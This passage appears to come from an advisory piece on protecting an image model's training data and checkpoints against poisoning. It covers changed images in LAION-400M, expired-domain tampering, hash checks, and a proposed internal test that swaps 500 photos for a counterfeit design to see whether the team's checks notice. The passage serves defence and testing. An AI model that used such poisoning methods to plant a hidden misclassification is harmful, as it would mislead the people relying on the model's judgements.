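Recording a hash of each photo and rejecting any that change is a remedy for photos, but strict checking could also throw away much of the training data. Carlini and colleagues found that 175 million images in LAION-400M had changed within about five months of its release, apparently for mostly harmless reasons. The remedy also works only if someone supplies and uses the hashes. Maintainers of six datasets in the study added integrity checks after the team contacted them, but three large datasets released later in 2023 came without hashes.

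With only 400,000 photos, the team would do better to check the labels once and keep its own copies. Storage for that many photos is inexpensive, and the owner of an expired domain could no longer change the training data. For checkpoints, the team can give the laptops a read-only key and keep the hash of each file somewhere the training machine can't write. None of these steps requires a robust model, so Raff and colleagues' main advice holds for this team even though their estimate for poisoning doesn't.

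The team can also improve its guess about the chance of noticing an attack. One member could secretly replace 500 photos in a test copy of the data with pictures of one counterfeit design, retrain the model, and hand it over for the usual checks. If the model accepts the counterfeit as genuine and nobody notices, the team has learned that its own checks can miss this kind of attack, which it couldn't have learned from any catalog.
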